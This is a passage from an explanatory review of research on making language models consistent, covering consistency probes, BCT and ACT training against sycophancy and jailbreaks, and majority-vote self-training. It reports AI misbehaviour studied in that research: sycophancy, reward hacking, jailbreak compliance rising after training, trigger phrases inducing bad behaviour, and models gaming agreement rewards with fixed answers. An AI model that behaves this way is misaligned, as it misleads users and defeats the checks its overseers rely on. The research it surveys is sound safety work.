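The consistency rule may not have been responsible for the earlier success. Farquhar and colleagues found that a standard statistical method, which finds the largest difference between the paired texts, made similar predictions without using the rule. They concluded that all these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. On the original tests, that feature usually matched the right answers.

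### Attempts to repair the search

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports some evidence that is more favourable to contrast-consistent search. The method finds some feature that different sets of questions share, rather than just learning an unrelated trick for each one. However, many different probes satisfied the rule and scored well, so it is hard to know which of them, if any, represents what the model believes. Probes with random settings also scored above 50%, so part of the apparent success required no search.

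*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search. It sorts the activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately, so that a difference such as the one between "Banana" and "Shed" no longer dominates. This makes sense when the distraction is more prominent than the truth. But the adjustment can't distinguish distractions from other prominent features, so it might not help when a distraction is less prominent or varies within the clusters.

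The most thorough follow-up, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods on two Llama 3.1 models. On maths problems, the methods did worse when some solutions agreed with the user and others didn't. Varying the tense of a sentence, a much less noticeable difference, hardly mattered. Most methods separated political statements by political leaning instead of by truth, although the prompt clearly asked for truth.

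Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths. One method, which repeatedly used the model's own labels as examples, ended up labelling all the liberal answers as correct, which is simple and consistent but unrelated to truth.

Canavan and colleagues also tried adding easy questions with known answers. Like the neighbour test, these favour probes that match at least some correct answers. This sometimes helped, but no method worked reliably on all the problems they posed. In multiplication, a known answer at one point determines every other answer because the function is linear. No rule that strict connects easy questions to hard ones, so a probe that is right on the easy ones may track something other than correctness on the hard ones.

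These failures involved particular methods, and stricter consistency rules might do better. But in a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a 70% chance that the wider class of consistency-based methods won't be directly helpful.

### When witnesses agree

Philosophers have studied a similar question, whether agreement among witnesses makes their story more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) analyse it with probability theory. Agreement supports a story if the witnesses are independent and each has at least some credibility.

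Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely at the start. Five independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, all answer "yes". Each "yes" multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If each witness were right only half the time, their agreement would leave the probability at 50%, and if each were right 40% of the time, it would lower the probability to 12%.

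Agreement on a more specific answer can be stronger evidence that it is right. Suppose there are ten equally likely answers, and two independent witnesses are each right only 30% of the time and otherwise pick one of the nine wrong answers at random. If both give the same answer, it has a 62% chance of being right, because people who make independent mistakes rarely make the same one. Their agreement is weaker evidence if one wrong answer is especially popular.

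Witnesses are independent here if someone who already knows the right answer would learn nothing from one witness about what the next will say. Repeated answers from one language model don't meet this condition, even if the tester draws each of them separately, because they all depend on what that model has learned.

Suppose a model has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question, which it gives in 95% of samples, and that this answer is right for 80% of questions. A single sample is then right 77% of the time. Five independent witnesses with that accuracy would be right 99.8% of the time when they all agreed, but five samples from this model would be right only 80% of the time when they all agreed. Their agreement almost certainly shows the model's usual answer, which is wrong for one question in five.

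Rewordings have the same weakness to the extent that the model repeats its mistakes across wordings. Answers from different models are usually less dependent on each other, although strong models share many mistakes. With only one model, a tester's best option may be to ask for the same quantity in ways that require different facts and methods. For example, the model could estimate a city's population directly, then again from the number of households and their average size. Agreement between those estimates is better evidence than agreement between two wordings of the direct question, although the model could still have learned all its figures from the same mistaken source.

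Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson also proved that greater coherence doesn't always make a set of claims more probable, even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable and other things are equal. So a score for how well a model's answers fit together can't, by itself, measure how likely they are to be true.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of correctness if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect:

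odds of being right after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass).

In Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's test on financial questions, 93% of right answers passed the checks, but so did 60% of wrong ones. Passing therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.5. If only 1% of wrong answers had passed, it would have multiplied those odds by more than 90. Adding rules helps only to the extent that they catch wrong answers that would otherwise pass.

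A tester can make a pass more informative by linking the questions to a few whose answers are known, for example by asking the model with the shifted dates how long ago the war ended. The tester can also make it more informative by choosing questions that the same mistake is unlikely to affect in the same way.

Estimating how often wrong answers pass the checks requires an answer key for at least some questions. Applying that estimate to harder questions assumes that wrong answers to them pass about as often. This assumption could fail if the model's mistakes on harder questions are more systematic.

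It could also fail if developers use the checks in training. A model may learn to pass them by correcting its mistakes or by making them consistent with each other. In the second case, more wrong answers will pass than before, and the old estimate will make the model look more reliable than it is.

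## Can a model be trained to stop contradicting itself?

Training can stop some of a model's contradictions. Prompts, repairs to finished answers and extra training can each make a model follow a chosen rule more often, but the improvement often doesn't extend to other rules, and sometimes the model breaks those more often than before. In one study, training almost stopped models from changing their answers to match a user's suggestion, but the same models still agreed with users far too often on a different test.

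A tester can check only a limited number of rules. If training on some rules made a model follow others too, developers could train on a few and use the rest to test whether the model had become more consistent in general. If training improves consistency only on the trained rules, a good score on them is weak evidence about the untrained ones.

### Asking for consistency in the prompt

Fluri and colleagues tried prompting as a simple stand-in for training. They told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to first write the opposite question and then answer both. For example, if the model was asked whether women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, it would first write a question asking whether they will make up half or less. If it was asked the second question, it would write the first. The model reasons about the same pair in both cases, so its answers should be consistent.

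A second prompt told the model to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that instead. These are the shares of tests with a strong violation:

| Model and prompt | Negation | Rewording | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question first | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form first | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, ordinary prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
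| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question first | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard form first | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

Writing the opposite question first clearly improved GPT-4's results on the negation rule, cutting strong violations from 19 to 5 out of 175. GPT-4 got worse on the other two rules, rewording and Bayes' rule, but by only five tests each, so chance could explain either change. The decline on rewording is a little more believable because GPT-3.5-turbo also got worse on it, from 32 to 43 violations out of 104. On Bayes' rule, GPT-3.5-turbo improved.

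The negation prompt probably works for the same reason that models contradict themselves less within a single chat, which is that the model can see the related question. That would also explain why the gain is narrow, since the prompt includes the question used in the negation check but not those used in the other checks.

The standard-form prompt didn't reduce rewording violations for either model. The models didn't convert different wordings into the same standard form, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the complicated instructions also made the answers worse. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

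### Repairing the forecasts afterwards

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's forecasts without changing the model. Given a question, the program writes one or more related questions and asks the model for a forecast on each. It then replaces all the forecasts with the nearest set that contains no contradiction (the prices to which their imaginary trader would move the market) and returns the new forecast for the original question.

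When the related question is a rewording, the repaired forecast is an average of the two originals on the log-odds scale. If L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), then

L(repaired forecast) = ½ [L(first forecast) + L(second forecast)].

One pass of this doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. To repair the first forecast, the program averages 50% and 60% and returns about 55%. When someone asks the second question, the program rewords that one, averages 60% and 70% and returns about 65%. The two answers are still ten points apart, as they were before the repair.

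Repeating the process reduces the contradictions further. A second pass averages the repaired forecasts of 55% and 65% to get 60%. After four passes, each forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts for five successive rewordings, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Two neighbouring questions then share four of their five forecasts, so their answers are usually closer together. Paleka and colleagues prove that the contradictions shrink towards zero if the repeated passes settle on values strictly between 0% and 100%. Negation needs less repetition because negating a question twice gives something close to the original, so the repairs to a question and its negation use nearly the same pair of forecasts.

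They tested the method on GPT-4o-mini with questions drawn from news articles. For seven of the ten rules, the table gives the share of checks that failed after four rounds of repair. In the last column, each round used a new related question and the rule that a forecast must equal the weighted average of its conditional versions.

| Rule checked | No repair | Repaired for negation | For rewording | For both | For weighted average |
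|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Rewording | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Weighted average | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| A implies B | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Both events | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| A, or B but not A | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| *Average profit, all ten rules* | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
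| *Brier score* | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced failures of the rule it targeted, and repairing for negation and rewording together reduced failures of both. But after the negation repair, failures of the rule for two events happening together more than tripled, and the average contradiction over all ten rules was about 50% larger than before.

Paleka and colleagues don't explain that rise, but it could happen as follows. Suppose a model gives A a 20% chance, the opposite of A 80%, and "A and B" 10%, which are all consistent. But it misjudges the opposite of "A and B", a more awkward question, at 40%. The negation repair leaves A at 20% but raises "A and B" to about 29%. The program has removed one contradiction by spreading an error from a badly judged question to a well judged one, and this creates another contradiction because "A and B" can't be more likely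 than A.

The weighted-average repair did better. It reduced the average size of the contradiction on all ten rules, including those it didn't target, and slightly improved the Brier score. More negation checks failed than before, so the improvement on that rule came from removing some large contradictions, while many small ones remained. Some of the benefit may also come from asking more questions and averaging the answers. Yuan and colleagues found with GPT-5.1 that this alone makes forecasts more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would be with a model that considers the related questions before it forecasts.

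They concluded that neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules improved reliably. They could test only a few combinations because the method is expensive. Repairing for all ten rules takes 49 model calls per question, and each further pass multiplies that by 49. They estimated that one pass with GPT-4o-mini would cost about 2 cents per question, and four passes about $2,500 per question.

### Training a model on its own answers

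Prompting and repair don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they can't show how training would generalise. In 2024, James Chua and colleagues introduced a training method called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It targets sycophancy and similar failures, where something irrelevant in the prompt changes the answer. The consistency rule is that adding a misleading cue must not change the answer.

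The method has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options, and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the same question. For example, the user now says that they like the option "5".
3. Train the model to produce the recorded answer when it sees the prompt with the cue.

In the third step, training minimises

−ln p(clean answer | prompt with cue),

so the model learns to make its own earlier answer more probable despite the cue. Nobody has to write a correct answer. If the clean answer was wrong, however, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

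Activation consistency training, or ACT, is a newer variant from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. It works on the model's internal state instead of its answers. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. ACT records these numbers for the clean prompt and trains the model to produce the same ones when the cue is present. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

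‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h is the list of numbers at that layer and position, and h₀ is the list from the model before training. It compares only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model unstable.

The researchers first checked that the idea could work by overwriting the model's internal state directly. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the prompt with the cue, but replaced its internal activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only one layer, the rate was 65%. ACT, which is meant to build the same effect into the weights, reached 64% on this model.

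### What the training did to sycophancy

For training, Irpan and colleagues used questions from three sets, covering science and difficult reasoning, with a user who preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on different questions, from the exam benchmark MMLU. These are the shares of questions on which each model did not choose the wrong answer that the user suggested:

| Model | Untrained | After BCT | After ACT |
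|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

BCT removed roughly a quarter to a third of the cases in which a model chose the suggested answer. BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, BCT's gain was small and ACT's was within the margin of error. Gemini also had less room to improve, since a model will sometimes choose the suggested answer through ordinary error rather than because it was suggested. The researchers ran Gemini with its extended reasoning turned off.

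Using the model's own answers as targets seems to matter. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90% to 66% when the researchers trained it on answers that the much older GPT-3.5-turbo had written. With BCT, it fell by about one point.

A later study reached a very different verdict on BCT. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared both methods on five open-weight models, two of which Irpan and colleagues had also used. They measured the pull of a suggestion as

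P(model chooses the suggested answer, with the cue) − P(model chooses it without the cue),

which removes the honest mistakes. They also ran a separate sycophancy test of 999 questions from Anthropic, on which a model that is not sycophantic would agree with the user 50% of the time.

| Model | Pull of the suggestion: untrained | After BCT | After ACT | Agreement on Anthropic's test: untrained | After BCT | After ACT |
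|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 points | 41.8 | 2.1 | 90.4% | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 | 91.7% | 46.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 25.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 30.9 | 33.1 | 1.1 | 87.7% | 82.7% | 79.1% |

Here ACT almost eliminated the effect of the suggestion, while BCT reduced it by about a fifth on average and slightly increased it in Qwen 3 8B. Two new methods that match other parts of the internal state also did much better than BCT. One of them, which matches where the model directs its attention, did at least as well as ACT on these questions.

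The different measures explain only part of the disagreement. If Irpan and colleagues picked the wrong suggestion at random, a third of the mistakes a model makes on its own would match it by chance. With those matches subtracted, the suggestion's pull on Gemma 3 27B fell from about 26 points to 15 with BCT and to 14 with ACT. On the same benchmark, Gautam and colleagues found that it fell from 45 points to 41 with BCT and to about zero with ACT. They therefore found a smaller effect from BCT than Irpan and colleagues did, and a larger one from ACT.

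Differences in the training set-ups may be responsible. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and reported the best run, and they adjusted all the weights in the attention blocks. Gautam and colleagues trained a small add-on to those weights, using a technique called LoRA that needs fewer computing resources. That could have made BCT less effective, but it wouldn't explain why ACT did so much better. It is hard to say which method is better until someone tests both set-ups side by side. Both studies found that some form of consistency training reduces this kind of sycophancy on questions the model hasn't seen in training.

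A model that learns to ignore a user's opinion might also learn to ignore useful information. Someone who writes "I've already restarted the router" wants that to change the answer. Irpan and colleagues raise this risk and say their tests were not exhaustive.

### Does the training carry over to other cues?

Anthropic's questions test the same general rule as the training, that a user's opinion shouldn't change the answer, but in a different form. ACT had almost removed the effect of a suggestion, yet on these questions the models still agreed with the user 74% to 88% of the time. It removed only about a quarter of the agreement above 50%. BCT was even less effective for four of the models but, oddly, cut Gemma 3 27B's agreement from 92% to 46%. Gautam and colleagues list this test among those that consistency training has not solved.

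They also trained Gemma 3 27B on one kind of misleading prompt and tested it on others. BCT on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) reportedly reduced the pull of a user's suggestion to 42% of its original size, though the model had seen no sycophancy examples. That would be a bigger reduction than the same model got from BCT on sycophancy itself. The figure may be unreliable, because its column in the published table seems to mix ratios with raw values. The 0.04 entry for a model trained on sycophancy matches the raw pull rather than the ratio.

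Transfer can also do harm. Training the model to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers made it comply with 87% of jailbreaks, up from 49%. It had apparently learned to keep cooperating under pressure, even when the request was dangerous.

The effect of training can depend on the order of the text in the prompt. Harmless biographical facts about a figure such as Hitler can lead a model to answer as that person would. When the facts came before the question, a BCT-trained version of Gemma 3 27B scored 33 points better than the untrained model for Hitler. When they came after the question, the trained version scored 23 to 39 points worse for every figure in the comparison.

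Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop a particular phrase in the instructions from triggering bad behaviour. After the training, paraphrases and indirect versions of the phrase triggered it in at most 4% of responses on each of three datasets. The main exception was a generic prompt telling the model to be malicious, which still had a noticeable effect. So training against one cue can also work against similar ones, but developers can't assume that it will.

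### From misleading cues to logical rules

BCT and ACT both rely on one of the two prompts being better. The clean prompt has no misleading cue, so its answer becomes the target and only the other answer has to change. With logical rules, there is usually no such reason to prefer one answer over the other. In the World Cup example, training could remove the contradiction by raising Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage or by lowering its chance of winning the tournament.

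Pres and colleagues propose an objective that covers both situations. Let φ be a score for a set of related questions and answers, equal to 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training would then choose the model's weights θ to maximise

ℒ(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

where ℒ is an ordinary training objective, such as imitating good answers, E is the average over the model's possible answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

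They mainly argue that ordinary training scores each answer separately, while contradictions occur between answers. A sycophantic reply can look sensible until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite opinion. More data might eventually fix this, but they argue that developers have nearly used up the easily obtained text and the inconsistencies remain. They also argue that specifying how answers should relate is often easier than specifying the right answer to each question.

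A developer could optimise the objective by reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward. According to Pres and colleagues, most earlier work has used a simpler method, in which the model answers a batch of related questions, a filter discards contradictory sets of answers, and the developer trains the model on the rest. They describe deductive closure training, introduced by Akyürek and colleagues in 2024, as using a similar objective for facts. It aims to make a model that learns a new fact also reject the statements that the fact rules out. If the model learns that a company has moved its headquarters from Paris to Lyon, it should stop saying that the headquarters is in Paris.

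Without the ℒ term, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would get the best possible score on negation and rewording. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that such degenerate solutions exist. They suggest either keeping the ordinary objective, so that training still rewards helpful, specific answers, or adding consistency training at the end, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They don't establish how much ability a model might lose on questions whose answers should depend on context.

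Another objection is that training for consistency may be unnecessary. Researchers have often built known regularities into a model's design, only to see larger general-purpose models overtake it. Pres and colleagues reply that their proposal constrains a model's behavior, not its design. But Chandak and colleagues trained a small forecasting model for accuracy, not consistency, and it became more consistent anyway. A developer with enough questions that have known answers might do just as well to train on those. The case for training on consistency is stronger when the answers aren't known, although the ℒ term can then do least to keep the model accurate.

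Pres and colleagues suggest that training a model on some consistency rules may also help it with rules it has never practised, just as models that learn to follow some instructions become better at following new kinds of instruction. They present this as a possibility, not a result. The studies by Irpan and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because all their training asks for the same behaviour with and without some cue or context. They didn't test, for example, whether a model trained to ignore a user's opinion also gets better at negation.

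Paleka and colleagues suggest two ways to make such training broader. One is to sample a few rules at random for each question, to avoid applying all ten. The other is to have a second model look for the checks that the first is most likely to fail, which would make it harder for the first to do well by learning a few fixed patterns.

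## Does training for consistency make a model more correct?

Training for consistency often makes a model more accurate at first, as long as its most common answers are usually right. But without an answer key, this training can only strengthen what the model already tends to say, including its mistakes. In experiments on maths, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed, even as the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other. Once a developer has trained a model to pass a check, passing it is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

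### What the training strengthens

The simplest form of consistency training rewards agreement across samples. The model answers a question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the samples that gave this answer more likely. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, does this on the very questions the model has to answer. A sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise.

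Suppose a model answers question A correctly in 70% of samples and question B in 30%, and that all its wrong answers to B are the same. With 32 samples per question, the right answer wins almost every vote on A, and the wrong answer wins almost every vote on B. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, this happens:

| Rounds of training | Right answers to A | Right answers to B |
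|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

The average over the two questions stays at 50%. On a set with 80 questions like A and 20 like B, accuracy would rise from 62% to about 80%, but a majority vote would have scored 80% before any training. The training is useful because it lets the model give the winning answer on the first attempt, but it doesn't change which answer wins. To do better than the original vote, the model has to learn something from one question that helps it with another.

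A right answer can win with fewer than half the samples. If the wrong answers to B were spread over seven options with 10% each, the right answer would win with 30%, and training would make it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general version of this result, in which the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the case where a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows each round.

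### Where it has helped

In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues introduced deductive closure training, an early example of consistency training that uses logical relations between statements instead of repeated samples. The model writes statements that follow from or contradict a set of starting texts, works out which of them can be true together, and trains on those. They reported that this made the model more accurate at judging factual claims, even when it had written the starting texts itself. When the texts come from a trusted source, the method has a correct starting point, which majority-vote training lacks.

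Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. The version for large datasets in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) works as follows:

1. The model labels every question, for example by marking proposed solutions to maths problems as right or wrong.
2. A program removes contradictions between the labels, such as two solutions with different results that both count as right.
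3. The program splits the questions into groups, keeping logically related questions together.
4. For each group, it trains the model on all the other groups, has the trained model relabel the group, and removes any new contradictions.
5. It trains the model on the combined labels and repeats the process.

The fourth step favours labels that the model can predict from the other labels. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, ICM and several similar methods have matched training on true labels. The paper measures coherence as the probability that the original model assigns to all the answers together. It argues that optimizing coherence works because the model has already learned a great deal from its training text, so it calls the full process semi-supervised.

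That explanation also implies that ICM should find the right labels if they form the pattern most natural to the model, and other labels otherwise. Canavan and colleagues saw the second outcome when another method that reused the model's own labels marked every liberal political answer as correct.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gains from majority votes. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. At its peak, the model's accuracy roughly doubled with each training set. With two of the sets, this peak matched the best result of training with an answer key. With the third, DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final result with a key.

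These gains came on new problems, so the training did more than fix the model's answers to the questions it practised on. But it may mainly have taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer that would have won a vote. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on test questions, its voted answers improved only slightly.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) also reports good results from adding majority-vote training to another method. With Qwen3 8B, the combination did best on every maths benchmark when the model had first practised on relevant problems from an existing collection.

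### Gains from wrong labels

An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the majority answers were right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced some right answers in the training answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models did worse once half were wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning.

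One plausible explanation is that the reward mostly brings out skills the Qwen models learned earlier, such as working through a problem in steps. If so, almost any reward that encourages those habits would help. This would explain why the gains depend so much on the model, but it would also make them weak evidence that agreement is a good guide to truth.

### How it collapses

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as its reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training for more than two passes through an easier set led to a similar collapse.

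A model that gives one fixed answer to everything earns the full reward on every question without doing any maths, and the reward does not favour right answers over this shortcut. This is worse than what happens with questions A and B, where the model keeps a separate answer to each question and many of those answers are right.

Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes early success followed by collapse, and *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on majority votes. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only a Qwen model with extra maths training improved. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

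Even the successful runs of Rahman and colleagues used an answer key to select problems. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the problem only if at least one answer was right and at least one was wrong. This removed the problems that the model always got wrong, where a majority vote can only reinforce a mistake.

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent the collapse:

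- **Stop early.** Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fix the labels in advance.** They also took the majority votes once, from the original model, and trained on those. The model could then no longer earn a reward by making its own answers uniform. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.
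- **Use easier questions.** Training on the third of the problems with the largest majorities prevented the collapse over three passes through the data. Accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with an answer key.
- **Use few questions.** With only 30 test questions, the model settled on one answer to each and stopped changing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also reports that small datasets prevent collapse.
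- **Watch each question.** *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often the lead changes, and intervenes when the right answer seems to be losing its majority.
- **Teach reasoning first.** Rahman and colleagues got a small Llama model to improve with majority votes after training it on worked solutions. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't help.
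- **Check answers with a tool.** *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to correct a popular wrong answer before the model trains on it.

Early stopping needs some known answers, the worked solutions that Rahman and colleagues used all had verified final answers, and a tool also brings in outside information. The other remedies don't need known answers, but they mostly limit how far training can move the model from its original answers. They can preserve the early gains, but they don't identify which of the model's frequent answers are wrong.

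### Training models that already have a fault

Majority votes on maths problems strengthen right and wrong answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether consistency training also strengthens bad behaviour. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, created 108 deliberately faulty models from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model one of four faults:

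- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing a program that only works on the test cases.
- **Broad misbehaviour:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice (researchers call this emergent misalignment).
- **A false shortcut:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer. One user says, for example, that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, when it is 7.

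They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were ACT and BCT, which train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. In the other five, the faulty model wrote answers to new prompts and trained on them. One of the five picked the most confident of three answers, and another used a separate ranking model to choose between answers produced in different ways. A third kept only answers that agreed across formats. The last two had the model revise its draft or add a score to its answer. This is a broad definition of consistency, since revising a draft doesn't involve comparing two answers for contradictions.

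The table shows how much each fault changed, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The fourth column shows the results of a control, in which the model wrote one answer to each prompt and trained on it without selection or revision. The researchers ran the control on four of the five smaller models.

| Fault | Rate before | Five answer-writing methods, average | Own answers only (control) | ACT | BCT |
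|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −9.1 | −7.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour | 18% | −1.8 | −0.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| False shortcut | 40% | −0.3 | +1.2 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +4.2 | −0.7 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Training for consistency mostly reduced reward hacking and broad misbehaviour but increased sycophancy. Results varied widely between runs. For example, choosing between answers produced in different ways cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average but increased it in about a fifth of runs.

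The large reductions from ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. The paper reports scores of 28% and 26% on the exam benchmark MMLU after these two methods, compared with about 52% after the others, and random guessing would score 25%. A model that can barely answer exam questions may also have become too weak to exploit a grader. (These scores don't fit the averages that the paper gives for each original model, so some of them may be wrong.)

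### When selection makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani also proved when choosing among a model's answers makes a fault more common. Suppose a method samples k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the chance that an answer has the fault never falls as its score rises, selection can't make the fault rarer and usually makes it more common, and the effect grows with k. If that chance never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

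For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. Overall, 50% of its answers are sycophantic. The higher-scoring of two answers has a high score 75% of the time, so the probability that it is sycophantic is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55%. With three answers, the probability is 57.5%.

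In the experiments, however, the score usually predicted misbehaviour poorly. The chance of misbehaviour typically varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection should have had little effect. The control supports this for reward hacking, since training on the model's own answers without selection reduced it by 7.1 points, close to the 9.1-point average for the five methods. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from retraining the model on its own outputs rather than from consistency. The researchers report that two methods, revising drafts and choosing between differently produced answers, did clearly better than the control on reward hacking.

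A separate test supported the same conclusion, because taking a single answer worked about as well as choosing among up to 16. But its numbers are hard to trust, because Africa and Mani give the same 23% starting rate of reward hacking for it and for a related test where they report a drop of 39 points, which is impossible from 23%.

Sycophancy rose under most of the methods but not in the control. Africa and Mani suggest that selection is responsible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Of the five answer-writing methods, revising a draft (+7.8) and self-scoring (+6.0) had the largest average increases, and both produced one final answer per prompt without choosing among several.

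The average increase also comes mostly from one model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. The overall average was 4.2 points, so the increase in the other three small models must have averaged less than a point. Developers who apply consistency training to a finished chat model may therefore see little increase in sycophancy.

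These results seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, who used ACT and BCT to *reduce* sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually fine. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers they trained on could be sycophantic too. This explanation is less convincing for ACT and BCT, because the clean prompt in their published example contains no user opinion to agree with.

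Their broader explanation is that training strengthens a model's consistent faults and weakens its intermittent ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. All ten runs on the two 70-billion-parameter models increased reward hacking, by 23 points on average. This may also fit the explanation, perhaps because larger models cheat more systematically. But those runs used only one random seed per model, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

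### What training does to the check

Training can make a model more accurate and still ruin the check that a tester would use on it. Take the earlier set of 80 questions like A and 20 like B, and suppose the tester asks each question twice and compares the answers:

| | Before training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are right | 62% | 80% |
| Pairs that agree | 58% | 99% |
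| Right when the pair agrees | 71% | 80% |
| Right when the pair disagrees | 50% | 50% |

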